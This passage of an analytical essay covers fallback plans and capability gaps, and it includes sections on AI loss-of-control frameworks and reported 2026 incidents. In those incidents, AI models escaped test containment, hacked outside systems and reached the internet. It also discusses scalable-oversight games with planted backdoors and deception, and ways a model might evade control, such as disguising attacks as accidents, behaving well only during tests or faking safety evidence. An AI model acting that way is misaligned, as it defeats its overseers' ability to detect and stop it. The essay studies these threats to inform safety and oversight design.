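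The options are reportedly to retaliate, to hold fire, to let the commander decide, or to put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia. The third option makes the commander a delegate. The others are closer to a fixed plan, written by someone who couldn't know who would attack or why.

The commander switches to the fallback when communications from home stop. He or she reportedly checks, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. One silent station would be a poor trigger, because an enemy could jam it or a technician could switch it off by mistake, so the commander needs several signs that are unlikely to fail at the same time.

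An attacker can't prevent retaliation by capturing or threatening the prime minister, because the letter containing the order is already at sea. The letter can deter an attack even if it doesn't contain an order to retaliate. If an attacker thinks there is a 10% chance that it does, and would lose 1,000 from retaliation, the expected loss is 100. The prime minister can therefore secretly choose not to retaliate and keep the full deterrent effect, as long as nobody finds out.

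Sweden made a different kind of commitment by telling its population that if another country attacks, any report that resistance is to end is false. This message has appeared in civil-defence brochures first issued during the Second World War, and the government sent updated versions to households in 2018 and 2024.

False orders to stop fighting have appeared in real wars. On 9 April 1940, the day Germany invaded Norway, Vidkun Quisling announced on the radio that he had taken power and told Norwegians to stop resisting. In March 2022, hackers released a fake video in which President Zelensky appeared to tell Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Ukrainian officials had warned of such a fake two weeks earlier, and Zelensky quickly denied that the message was his.

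The notice makes it pointless to forge a surrender order. Each soldier knows that such an order is false and that the others have read the same brochure, so nobody needs to wonder whether the next unit has given up. The notice also protects against a surrender order from the real Swedish prime minister, given at gunpoint.

The drawback is that a government with good reasons to stop fighting loses its quickest way to tell its soldiers. The Japanese army sent Hiroo Onoda, an intelligence officer, to the Philippine island of Lubang in December 1944. He dismissed leaflets announcing the end of the war as enemy tricks and fought on until March 1974, when his former commander travelled to the island to relieve him in person. He and his companions killed islanders in the meantime. A commitment to ignore orders therefore needs a way to end it that the opponent can't imitate, such as a visit from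 someone the soldiers know.

### When to announce a fallback

The British letters deter only because other governments know they exist, and the Swedish notice works only if the public has read it. But a secret escape route loses its value if the neighbour learns of it.

The choice depends on whether knowing about the fallback makes the neighbour less likely to attack by enough to outweigh the help it gives an attacker. Suppose independence is worth 100 to the small state and the neighbour attacks with probability 0.4. A hidden fallback saves 50 after an attack, and an announced one saves only 30, because the neighbour can prepare for it. Hiding the fallback gives an expected result of

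0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 50 = 80.

If announcing it lowers the probability of attack to 0.2, the expected result rises to 86. If the probability falls only to 0.35, the expected result is 75.5 and the government should have kept quiet. Announcing breaks even at a probability of about 0.29.

Governments can also announce that a fallback exists but hide how it works. Britain acknowledges its letters of last resort but keeps their contents secret. Estonia could do the same by publicizing its data embassy in Luxembourg while keeping quiet about any further sites. A fallback that needs allies is harder to hide. Zariņš's powers, for example, would have been worthless if foreign governments had never heard of them.

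AI developers have an additional problem, because their models can learn from published text. If a company publicly describes a hidden test or a decoy, its next model may learn about it. Developers can safely announce fallbacks that don't depend on secrecy, such as cutting the power to a building.

### Plans for losing control of an AI system

Researchers have begun to write fallback plans for AI systems that escape human control. They disagree about what should set the plans in motion.

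In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should start an emergency response. They also found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or which warning signs were best. Companies and governments therefore had no agreed value of p at which to act and no agreed way to estimate p. The researchers urge developers to write escalation protocols and practise them regularly, and governments to consider mandatory reporting. They warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects the risk, so D shrinks while officials deliberate.

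*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes a warning scale based on a method that intelligence agencies use to anticipate attacks. The scale uses seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift in behaviour. At level 0, nobody has observed any of these. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research or controlled tests, level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers a consistent pattern across several uses. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the controls have failed and corrective measures no longer work.

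The scale gives officials a common vocabulary. The Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that published the scale, ran two simulated crises and found that officials lacked one. But the levels describe evidence, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues leave concrete countermeasures to later publications. A government that moved from level 2 to level 3 would know that it should worry more, but not what to switch to.

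*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) sets out a framework that begins with the response to an incident. It covers only cases in which nobody controls an AI system any longer, and bringing it back under control would be impossible or enormously costly. Containment and recovery plans help only in the costly cases. The only remedy for the impossible ones is to prepare beforehand, so that recovery becomes extremely costly instead of impossible.

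Gruetzemacher then divides the costly cases by cause. In an accidental loss of control, the trouble comes from the way systems interact, as when trading programs drain a market faster than people can follow. In an adversarial one, an AI system deliberately works against human control. The proposed measures differ at each of three levels of severity:

| Severity class | Accidental: circuit breakers | Adversarial: escalation |
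|---|---|---|
| 0 | Automatic kill switches, isolated environments, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, targeted isolation, other AI systems sent against the rogue one |
| 1 | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, national network segmentation, emergency limits on computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing infrastructure, a coordinated international response |
| 2 | Shutdowns across several countries, cutting of cross-border links | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic damage |

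A circuit breaker acts automatically and resets quickly, like a stock-market trading halt or the emergency shutdown of a reactor. That suits accidents, which stop once someone breaks the connection that caused them. Escalation requires deliberate authorisation, and officials keep the measures in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because restoring the network while a hidden copy of the system survives would bring the threat back.

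This distinction is sensible, but an adversarial system has a strong reason to make its actions look like an accident. If it succeeds, people will respond with a measure designed for quick reset and switch it back on. Gruetzemacher places detection and verification outside the framework, so the framework offers little help in telling accidents from adversarial actions. A cautious operator could treat every incident as adversarial until shown otherwise, but stoppages after real accidents would then last longer.

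Officials responding to an attack also need to know who is behind it. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials advising the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to identify the attacker before they could shape an international response. A state could disguise its own attack as the work of a rogue AI, and retaliating against the wrong country could do more harm than the attack.

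For the impossible cases, Gruetzemacher proposes protections that rest on physical and mathematical limits, such as machines that act only with a cryptographic key held in hardware, or a physical switch that lets people quickly cut off the energy supply. As with the helmsman and the coin-tosser, the opponent gains little by predicting these protections. They push a superhuman system towards routes with a serious chance of failure or detection, such as persuading people, and the person who holds the key is then the obvious target.

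Gruetzemacher also argues that such preparation would deter an adversarial AI, because the AI would be less sure that a takeover would succeed. Deterrence works only on a system that weighs its chances and has something to lose by trying. A system that expects its developers to replace it next month may have little to lose.

The most drastic fallbacks are also the least reliable. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three ways to fight a rogue AI that had spread around the world: damaging electronics with the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion, shutting down the global internet, and releasing specialised "tool" AI against it. Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025) reports that the study found none of them reliable and all likely to cause severe collateral damage, with a risk of nuclear retaliation.

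The switching rule shows why a global shutdown is hard to use even in an emergency. Suppose a catastrophe would do 1,000 units of harm, a shutdown would do 200, and the shutdown has a 25% chance of stopping the catastrophe. If the catastrophe is coming, the shutdown prevents 250 units of harm on average, so officials should order it only if they are at least 80% sure that the catastrophe is coming. By the time they are that sure, the shutdown may be less likely to work. Operators need far less certainty to switch off an isolated computer for an hour, so they can do it while the evidence is still weak.

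### The incidents and pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so testers could measure their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

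The incident doesn't fit neatly into one level of the Institute for Security and Technology's scale. Level 1 covers behaviour that appears only in research, and this was a research evaluation. But the models also broke into another company's systems, and level 4 covers measurable harm.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI switched to a more restricted way of working. The company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for work that could execute code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. It then checked each type of work before allowing it to resume. It also paused for two weeks reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on the latest models it meant to release. When OpenAI published this account on 18 August, its largest planned run was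 still on hold.

In the same document, the trigger for a pause is a likely violation of a critical security boundary. When monitoring finds one, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. A team that is unsure should therefore stop, whereas most organisations carry on until someone proves there is a problem. The switching rule supports this default, because a pause of a few hours does far less harm than another break-in, even if most alarms are false. The monitoring is a larger burden, using roughly 20% as much computing power as OpenAI uses to run the models it monitors.

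The trigger failed a month later. On 20 September an agent in training reached the public internet from an environment meant to have no access to it. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) gives the timeline from OpenAI's incident report. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful query to an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

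About nine-tenths of the time between the first successful query and the stop came after someone had acknowledged the alert. Faster detection would have saved at most 12 minutes. 罗 (2026) reported for the Beijing News, in *小螺号｜OpenAI呼吁“踩刹车”背后*, that staff were confused about whether to pause. If OpenAI's 30-minute rule applied to this alert, staff should have stopped the run two hours earlier.

Detection also had gaps. 罗 reports that a later review found earlier attempts to contact outside services that the monitoring had not flagged correctly, and that one monitoring system did not cover this training environment. Nobody has suggested that the agent suppressed the alarm, but anyone who took the earlier lack of alarms as evidence of safety would have been wrong.

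OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. A company also needs a rule for switching back. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (TechSpot, 2026) gives conditions that are easier to test, saying that OpenAI had to validate its fixes and complete further adversarial testing. OpenAI also abandoned the training run involved and planned a new one. This makes sense if the model might have learned from its successful escape, since restarting the same run would bring back the same tendencies.

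In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's revised protections, which rely on defence in depth. A Japanese news summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that models now train without internet access, and that the system automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

Staff can also stop jobs through a central system called Control Room, which halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no working stop function. 日本時事新聞 attributes the delay to stored permissions that the system has to recheck, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

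The 35 seconds start only after someone decides to stop the job. If detection had taken as long as it did in September and people had then deliberated for a full half-hour, the agent would still have been online for about 43 minutes. A working automatic stop would have cut that to about 13 minutes. The halt system removes a delay in carrying out the decision, but confusion about whether to pause could still delay the decision itself by hours.

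OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that model output also stops if Control Room itself goes down, a design engineers call fail-safe. An AI system that disabled Control Room would therefore stop itself and gain nothing. In exchange, OpenAI accepts more false stops, since a fault in one central system can interrupt research across the company. The design doesn't protect against deception. If a system could make Control Room keep granting permissions after an order to stop, every job might be exposed at once because control is centralized.

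OpenAI has also proposed reversing the trigger, so that a training run stops unless there is enough evidence of safety. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The absence of an alarm would then not be enough to let a run continue. The opponent's best attack would shift from hiding evidence of danger to faking evidence of safety, for example by behaving well whenever it detects a test.

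Competitors disagreed about whether such pauses were necessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. TechSpot reported in September that Anthropic had since admitted that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. This doesn't prove that Anthropic should have paused, but it makes the August argument hard to accept.

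So far the companies have decided for themselves when to stop. Stan describes two bills in the US Congress that would provide for emergency shutdowns. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the secretary of homeland security order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system, whereas the AI Emergency Button Act would leave that decision to the companies. A company knows more about its own models, but it bears the full cost of a shutdown and only part of the harm from a disaster, so its C/D is higher than society's. A government bears more of the harm but has less information for estimating p.

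### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

OpenAI had an automatic stop in September that didn't work. A fallback can break without anyone noticing, because nobody uses it on an ordinary day. Phone numbers change, passwords expire, and the one engineer who knew the procedure takes another job.

Reliability engineers have a simple model of this. Suppose a dormant fallback breaks at a constant rate λ, and its owners test it every τ months and repair whatever they find. At a random moment, the probability that it is broken is

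1 − (1 − e^(−λτ)) / (λτ),

which is close to λτ/2 when λτ is small. If it breaks once every 20 months on average, λ is 0.05. Monthly tests leave a 2.5% chance that the fallback is broken when needed, and yearly tests leave a 25% chance. A fallback that nobody has tested for five years has a 95% chance of being broken. For the small state, a second escape plan might be worth much less than a monthly phone call to the captain who is supposed to carry out the first one.

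The formula assumes that a test finds every fault, but a discussion around a table can miss some. It can show that two departments each expected the other to give the order, but not that the switch is disconnected. A full drill would start with a realistic alarm, at an hour when senior staff are asleep, and end with a machine actually stopping. The ministers could time each step and compare the total with the time they expect the neighbour to need.

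OpenAI used a partial version of this method in July 2026 to test new monitoring for its internal agents. It recreated a small set of situations in which a model had misbehaved and ran the model again with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. Replaying old failures is a good check that a repair works, but it covers only misbehaviour that somebody has already noticed. OpenAI also has its strongest models continually try to break through the containment around its research systems, which can find failures that nobody had listed. But if the attacking models resemble the models being contained, both may avoid revealing certain routes.

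Drills also have to cover the people who take over. Suppose a hospital's staff have relied on an AI system to sort alarms for three years. The hospital may still have a written procedure for working without it, but its newer nurses have never done so. The fallback decays because the first course works well, so nobody has a reason to practise. Switching the system off for one planned shift every few months would show how much slower the staff had become, though those shifts would be somewhat less efficient.

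The law requires less than this. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help to run a power grid, to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the article does not require such plans or set how often to test them. Its security provisions concern attacks by unauthorised third parties, so they do not directly cover a system that works against its own operator. Article 14 requires a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, so neither article was written for incidents like OpenAI's.

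California's governor, Gavin Newsom, went further on testing with an executive order of 18 September, which, Stan reports, directs state officials to promote a shutdown mechanism for the most advanced models and to verify regularly that it works. Experts say a single switch may not be enough, because large models run across many data centres built to keep working when one fails, and a company may not control them all. Such backups also keep a dangerous system running, so a realistic drill has to find and stop every copy.

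A drill also gives information to the opponent. A neighbour that watches the ministers rehearse learns which airfield they will use and how long they take to get there, so the ministers can rehearse at several airfields and choose one only on the day. An AI system that has been through many shutdown tests may learn to recognise the next one and behave well until it is over. A developer can make some of its tests real shutdowns, so that a model that behaves well only during drills gains nothing by distinguishing drills from real shutdowns.

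## How large a capability gap has been overcome in games, oversight tests and wars

Drills can show that a fallback still works, but not how often the weaker side will need it, which depends on the size of the capability gap. Chess players have tested how much extra material makes up for a gap in skill, AI researchers have tested how well weaker models supervise stronger ones, and a political scientist has counted how often weak states hold out against strong ones.

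### What a 400-point gap means

Chess players compare their strength using Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points below the other's, the weaker player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Two equal players each expect to score ½. A player who is 400 points behind expects 1/11, or about 9%, and one who is 800 points behind expects 1/101, or about 1%.

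Suppose a contest has no draws, so that 9% is the weaker side's chance of winning. If it can survive a loss and try again, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

1 − (10/11)¹⁰ ≈ 0.61.

If the first loss is final, the weaker side's chance of winning stays at 9%, however many more attempts it had planned. One retry raises the chance to 17%, while narrowing the gap by 100 points before a single attempt would raise it only to 15%.

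Retries can't make up for a very large gap, though. To have at least an even chance of one success, the weaker side needs eight attempts when the gap is 400 points, 70 when it is 800 and almost 700 when it is 1,200. A capable opponent will also learn from each attempt, so later ones may be less likely to succeed than the first.

### Chess with missing pieces

A strong chess player can give a weaker one odds by starting without some pieces, which makes the game more equal. This is close to balancing a capability gap against a difference in resources.

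In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated his own rating at about 1100 and that of the engine Stockfish 14 at 3549. By the Elo formula, he could expect to win about one in 1.3 million games with equal pieces. When Stockfish started without its queen, he lost only one game in ten. When it started without two bishops, they split four games. Without a rook, it beat him about 20 times before he drew a game, and he needed about 30 more games to win one. He lost every game when it was missing only a knight.

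His method was to avoid blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1 and a queen 9, he began the queen-odds games with 39 points against 30, an advantage of 30%. If both sides lost all their bishops and knights, he would have 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%. Trading also left Stockfish with fewer pieces to set traps with. Once enough pieces are gone, a player can check every possible reply, but the ministers of the small state can't do that in an open-ended conflict.

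titotal was responding to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and had compared humanity fighting an advanced AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. The amateur can win, titotal answered, if he has an extra queen. He argued that there is always some imbalance in resources that no amount of intelligence can overcome. But he also thought that secrecy, betrayal and new technology would help the cleverer side more in a real conflict than in chess.

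### Engines that expect mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this experiment because it assumes that the other side will reply as well as possible. When it is a queen down, every move loses under that assumption, so its calculations rarely favor the moves that a human would find hard to answer.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that learned chess by playing against itself, without its queen against a fixed opponent. Leela won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% when it examined 800. At 20,000 positions it won only 25%, because deeper search made it play more like an engine in a game with equal material.

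Joshi's method lets Leela search the opponent's possible replies up to a limit, then freezes the probability of each reply, so the imagined opponent keeps making mistakes as Leela's own analysis gets deeper. With this change, Leela won 37% of games when searching 100 positions, 58% at 800 and 82% at 20,000.

The developers had already trained special networks for these games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training one on games in which Leela gave knight odds, meaning it started without one of its knights, to an engine that imitated strong human play. In an unofficial match at knight odds against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, it won 14 games, drew two and lost two. The best earlier result by an engine giving knight odds to grandmasters was three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches.

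Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast-chess players, did little better than Lenderman. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura lost 14–2 with an extra knight and 9.5–4.5 with an extra rook. He drew a match of even faster games in which Leela had no queen.

These results overturned titotal's reading of his experiment. By December 2025, Leela's developers estimated that a person with an extra queen needed to be close to international master level, one title below grandmaster, to break even in fast games. titotal's larger claim still holds, since some handicaps are too big even for Leela. A reader of a later post on these games, who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games in his life, eventually beat a version of Leela that played without its bishops and knights. But titotal's estimate of a queen's worth applied only to an opponent that had not prepared for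 human mistakes. Similarly, a government's estimate of how many soldiers would make up for its neighbour's cleverness may be wrong once the neighbour starts studying the government's ministers.

### Only one winner in March 2026

*Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes a public contest in which Leela started without its queen and its human opponents without one knight, which put the humans ahead by about six points of material. Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the bots, offered $300 to the first titled player who met a minimum online rating and got a winning score over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours.

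At first each player had three minutes for the whole game, or a roughly equivalent limit. Leela scored more than 86% over the first 300 games against strong players, so Kaufman let players add one second for every move. International masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 games at the slower speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster with a blitz rating above 2700, had a winning score, 20–14 after a losing first day. The next best, Felix Xie, lost 32–25, and nobody else came close to an even score.

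Beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move gave human players over a minute of thinking time on top of the three minutes they started with. Leela's results at the slower speed corresponded to a rating more than 100 points lower, though part of the drop may be because many of the players had practised at the faster speed first. Xiong thought that playing many one-minute games against the version without a queen had helped him.

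Longer games are better evidence of what the material is worth when people have time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event on 29 November 2025 in which each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. Leela still played at blitz speed, on home computers, one of which ran up to 12 games at once. Leela started 31 games without one of its rooks, and won 18, drew eight and lost five.

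The humans in those games had an average rating of 2166. Leela scored 22 points out of 31, which by the Elo formula puts it 155 points above them, at 2321. The developers estimate that a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook at this speed. If Leela without a handicap is about as strong as titotal's figure for Stockfish, the rook makes up for a gap of roughly 1,150 points. In level games, a player that far behind would score about one point in 750 games on average.

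The humans had to play almost perfectly to use this advantage. Lichess, the site that hosted the games, scores a player's accuracy by comparing each move with an engine's choice. No human won with an accuracy below 97%, and some lost with 90 to 92%. The winners usually simplified into an endgame they knew how to win.

In blitz, grandmasters from the world's top 50 did much worse with the same extra rook, winning nine games, drawing 11 and losing 39. The developers estimate that humans performed about 600 points worse in blitz than at the slower speed, slightly more than the 500 they would expect in ordinary chess. A weaker side with more resources therefore has good reason to slow a contest down, if it can use the extra time to think.

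### What the online games leave out

The prize events are small, and many of the players in Jerusalem were juniors, whose ratings often lag behind their real strength. The various Leela handicap bots had played over a million games online by December 2025, but those games are less reliable evidence.

*Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* plots results from one of these bots for 14 handicaps, by the human's rating and the time limit, and suggests reasons why the data may overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while those who are losing keep trying. Leela moves quickly, so its opponents may copy its pace and make avoidable mistakes. A reader added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and a rematch is always available. Many of the groups are also small, and one person who played more than a thousand games produced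 a visible spike in one graph. The post's guess is that such effects raised Leela's estimated ratings by a couple of hundred points.

But the bots could probably improve. They model human players in general, and a bot that studied a particular opponent's past games might set better traps.

Chess data can't show what happens when the stronger side can change the rules. Both players see the whole board and know exactly how much material they have, and Leela can't turn its opponent's pieces against them. A reader of titotal's post objected that a rogue AI would hide the conflict until it was sure of winning. Humanity might then never get to use its initial advantage in resources.

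### Measuring oversight of a stronger model

AI oversight is more like the small state's problem, because the weaker side often has to find out what the stronger one is doing. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set language models against each other in four games and rated each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent trying to escape oversight. They compared both ratings with the model's general Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer.

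Their model has three parts. Below some level of general ability g₁, a player is too weak for extra ability to help. Between g₁ and a higher level g₂, skill at the game rises in a straight line:

skill = E₁ + α(g − g₁),

where E₁ is the lowest skill level, g is general ability, and α is the number of points of skill that each point of general ability adds. Above g₂, skill stops rising because the player has mastered the game.

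The test used a game in which two players take turns adding between one and four to a running count, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who says 1, 6, 11 and 16 along the way can't lose. The models wrote programs to play the game, and those that found the winning method gained nothing from further intelligence, which is a reason for a weaker side to look for contests like this one.

None of the four oversight games was that simple. The researchers fitted lines to the results and used them to project how often oversight would succeed if the opponent's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's:

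| Game | The overseer's task | Who gained more from general ability | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find one hidden killer | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden flaw planted in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | Overseer | 9.4% |

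The 51.7% that makes Debate look by far the safest of the four games is barely better than guessing, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. Random play almost never wins the other three games.

In Backdoor Code, more capable models planted more successful backdoors mainly because more of their backdoors worked. Working backdoors from more capable models were no more likely to get past the overseer, so the result is less alarming than it looks. The backdoors were simpler than real attacks, which can be spread across many files.

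### Chains of overseers

The projected figures already include the benefit of using a chain of overseers, which Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. A trusted model oversees a slightly more capable one. If this succeeds, the second model becomes the trusted overseer of a third, and so on up to the model that people want to control. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

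Suppose the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally capable, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill to either side. If the opponent at one link is s points more capable than its overseer, that link holds with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((s − 400)/400)).

Shorter steps make each link safer but require more links. For three sizes of total gap, the best compromise gives:

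| Total gap | Success in one step | Success with the best chain | Links in that chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 50% | 58% | 2 |
| 800 | 9% | 33% | 4 |
| 1,600 | 0.1% | 11% | 8 |

The chain helps a great deal, but its success rate still falls as the final model becomes more capable. The best step stays at 200 points, and a link that size holds 76% of the time. Doubling the total gap doubles the number of links and squares the chance of success, which lowers it. As with the ministers' eight-part escape plan, every part has to work, but here the number of parts grows with the opponent's ability.

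If the game doesn't favour the overseer, a chain makes things worse. With no built-in advantage and a gap of 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps of 200 points succeed 6% of the time. Engels and colleagues prove that a single step is best in this case when ability helps both sides equally. In Backdoor Code, where ability helps the opponent more, they project that two steps are better only for a middle range of gaps.

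Repetition also works against the weaker side in oversight if a single failure means a permanent loss of control, because the overseer then has to win every time. An overseer that wins 99% of the time has only about an even chance of winning 69 contests in a row.

The researchers tested only single steps, so the results for chains depend on links failing independently. But an undetected failure at the second link would put an untrustworthy model in charge of the third. They also told the models to deceive rather than studying models that had learned to deceive, and used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o. In the war game, more capable models were no better at escaping, perhaps because they all tried similar strategies. That could change with models that plan better.

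### When a weaker overseer can keep up

*FormalJudge* (2026) suggests that the design of the check can matter as much as the size of the gap. It paired each of four sizes of judge with each of four sizes of agent, all from one family of models, using 200 deceptive and 200 honest records for each size of agent. Ordinary AI judges became less accurate as the agents grew, because larger agents produced more convincing fake files and made-up reasoning. The paper's own method uses formal verification, which checks claims against exact logical rules, and its lead over the best ordinary judge widened as the agents grew. Formal rules can catch only what someone thought to specify, so this advantage may not carry over to open-ended work.

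*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) also reduces part of the overseer's task to simple checks, such as matching pieces of text. In two test environments, a weaker monitor caught less deception at first and usually needed more training than a stronger one. Once it had adapted, deception was similarly low with either monitor. This is encouraging if early deception does little harm, but the weaker monitor has to remain in place while it is still learning.

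Debate is another way to help a weak judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), judges assessed solutions to programming problems. A judge smaller than the debaters scored 0.14 higher, on an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, when it heard a debate than when it heard one side alone. The advantage was only 0.03 for a judge the same size as the debaters, because that judge could already assess much of the work by itself.

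Extra rounds can also make up for a weak judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared training with one, two and three turns, in which one model argued, a second replied, and the first answered the reply. With a weakened judge, each extra turn helped, and three turns almost matched the accuracy of a normal judge with two. A preliminary test found no benefit from the third turn with a normal judge.

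But the result doesn't hold for every weak judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) kept the debater the same and changed only the judge. The finding stated in its title is hard to reconcile with the results on programming problems, though the tasks were different. It suggests that two judges equally far behind the debaters may not benefit equally from debate.

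More time doesn't always help people either. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) found that participants became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. They seem to have used some of that time to find reasons to agree with the system, whereas the chess players in Jerusalem found better moves when they had longer to think.

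### Weak states against strong ones

Wars have much higher stakes than games or laboratory tests, and there is a long record of them. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, studied conflicts from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was far more powerful. He measured power by multiplying a state's population by the size of its armed forces, and halved the stronger side's figure because strong states usually have commitments elsewhere. A war qualified if the stronger side still had at least five times as much power. In Vietnam in 1965, the ratio of American to North Vietnamese power was

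(194 million × 2.5 million) / 2 ÷ (19 million × 256,000) ≈ 50.

He then classified each side's strategy as direct or indirect. A direct approach tries to destroy or stop the other side's armed forces. An indirect approach attacks the other side's will to fight. The weaker side does this through guerrilla warfare, and the stronger side through what he calls barbarism, mainly systematic violence against civilians. The stronger side won 76% of the time when both used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of the time when their approaches differed.

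Arreguín-Toft attributes the difference to delay. Wars in which the two sides took opposite approaches lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years for the others. A strong state's public or rival leaders may give up on a war they expected to win quickly. Guerrillas also need somewhere to hide and people willing to help them. Russia eventually defeated the Murids of the Caucasus in 1859 by felling much of the forest in Chechnya, which let it bring heavy artillery within range of their mountain strongholds.

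The 63% figure is based on only 22 wars. A table from the later book version, reproduced in a reading note by the French Ministry of Defence (2013), lists 151 wars with matching approaches and 22 with opposite ones. At 63%, the weaker side "won" 14 of those 22. If they were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 80%. The weaker side had about 35 successes in wars with matching approaches, more than twice as many.

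These successes include the Korean War, because Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates and wars that were still going on as losses for the stronger side. He classified wars with several phases by the last one, or by an overall judgement if different strategies ran side by side. He says in his article that he coded the American war in Vietnam as a case of opposite approaches, but his list of wars has it as a case of the same approach. Moving it would raise the weaker side's rate only from 64% to 65%, but the discrepancy shows how much the coding depends on judgement. The list leaves the approach blank for more than 20 other wars.

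His theory also explains little of the change over time. His book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, reports that the stronger side won 88% of these wars between 1800 and 1849 but only 49% between 1950 and 1999. Over the same period, by the article's figures, the share of wars with opposite approaches rose from 6% to 22%. If the weaker side's success rate in each type of war had stayed constant, this shift would have raised its overall success rate by about seven percentage points, but it rose by 39. *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) offers another explanation, that modern mechanised armies learn less from local people than earlier armies did and so fight insurgents with worse information.

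Armies also didn't choose their strategies at random. A weak state with mountains, forests and a loyal population is more likely to choose guerrilla warfare, and might have held out longer than other weak states whatever strategy it chose. The data can't separate the effect of the strategy from the effect of the conditions that made it possible.

The larger problem with applying Arreguín-Toft's results to the small state is that he measured resources rather than capability. His list counts Japan as the weaker side against China in 1894 and Russia in 1904, and Israel as the weaker side in the Six-Day War of 1967. They had fewer people or soldiers than their opponents, but they arguably planned and fought better, so they were probably the more capable side. The small state has fewer resources and less skill than its opponent, unlike the weaker player in handicap chess, who has less skill but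 more material.

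## Overseeing AI systems that are more capable than their overseers

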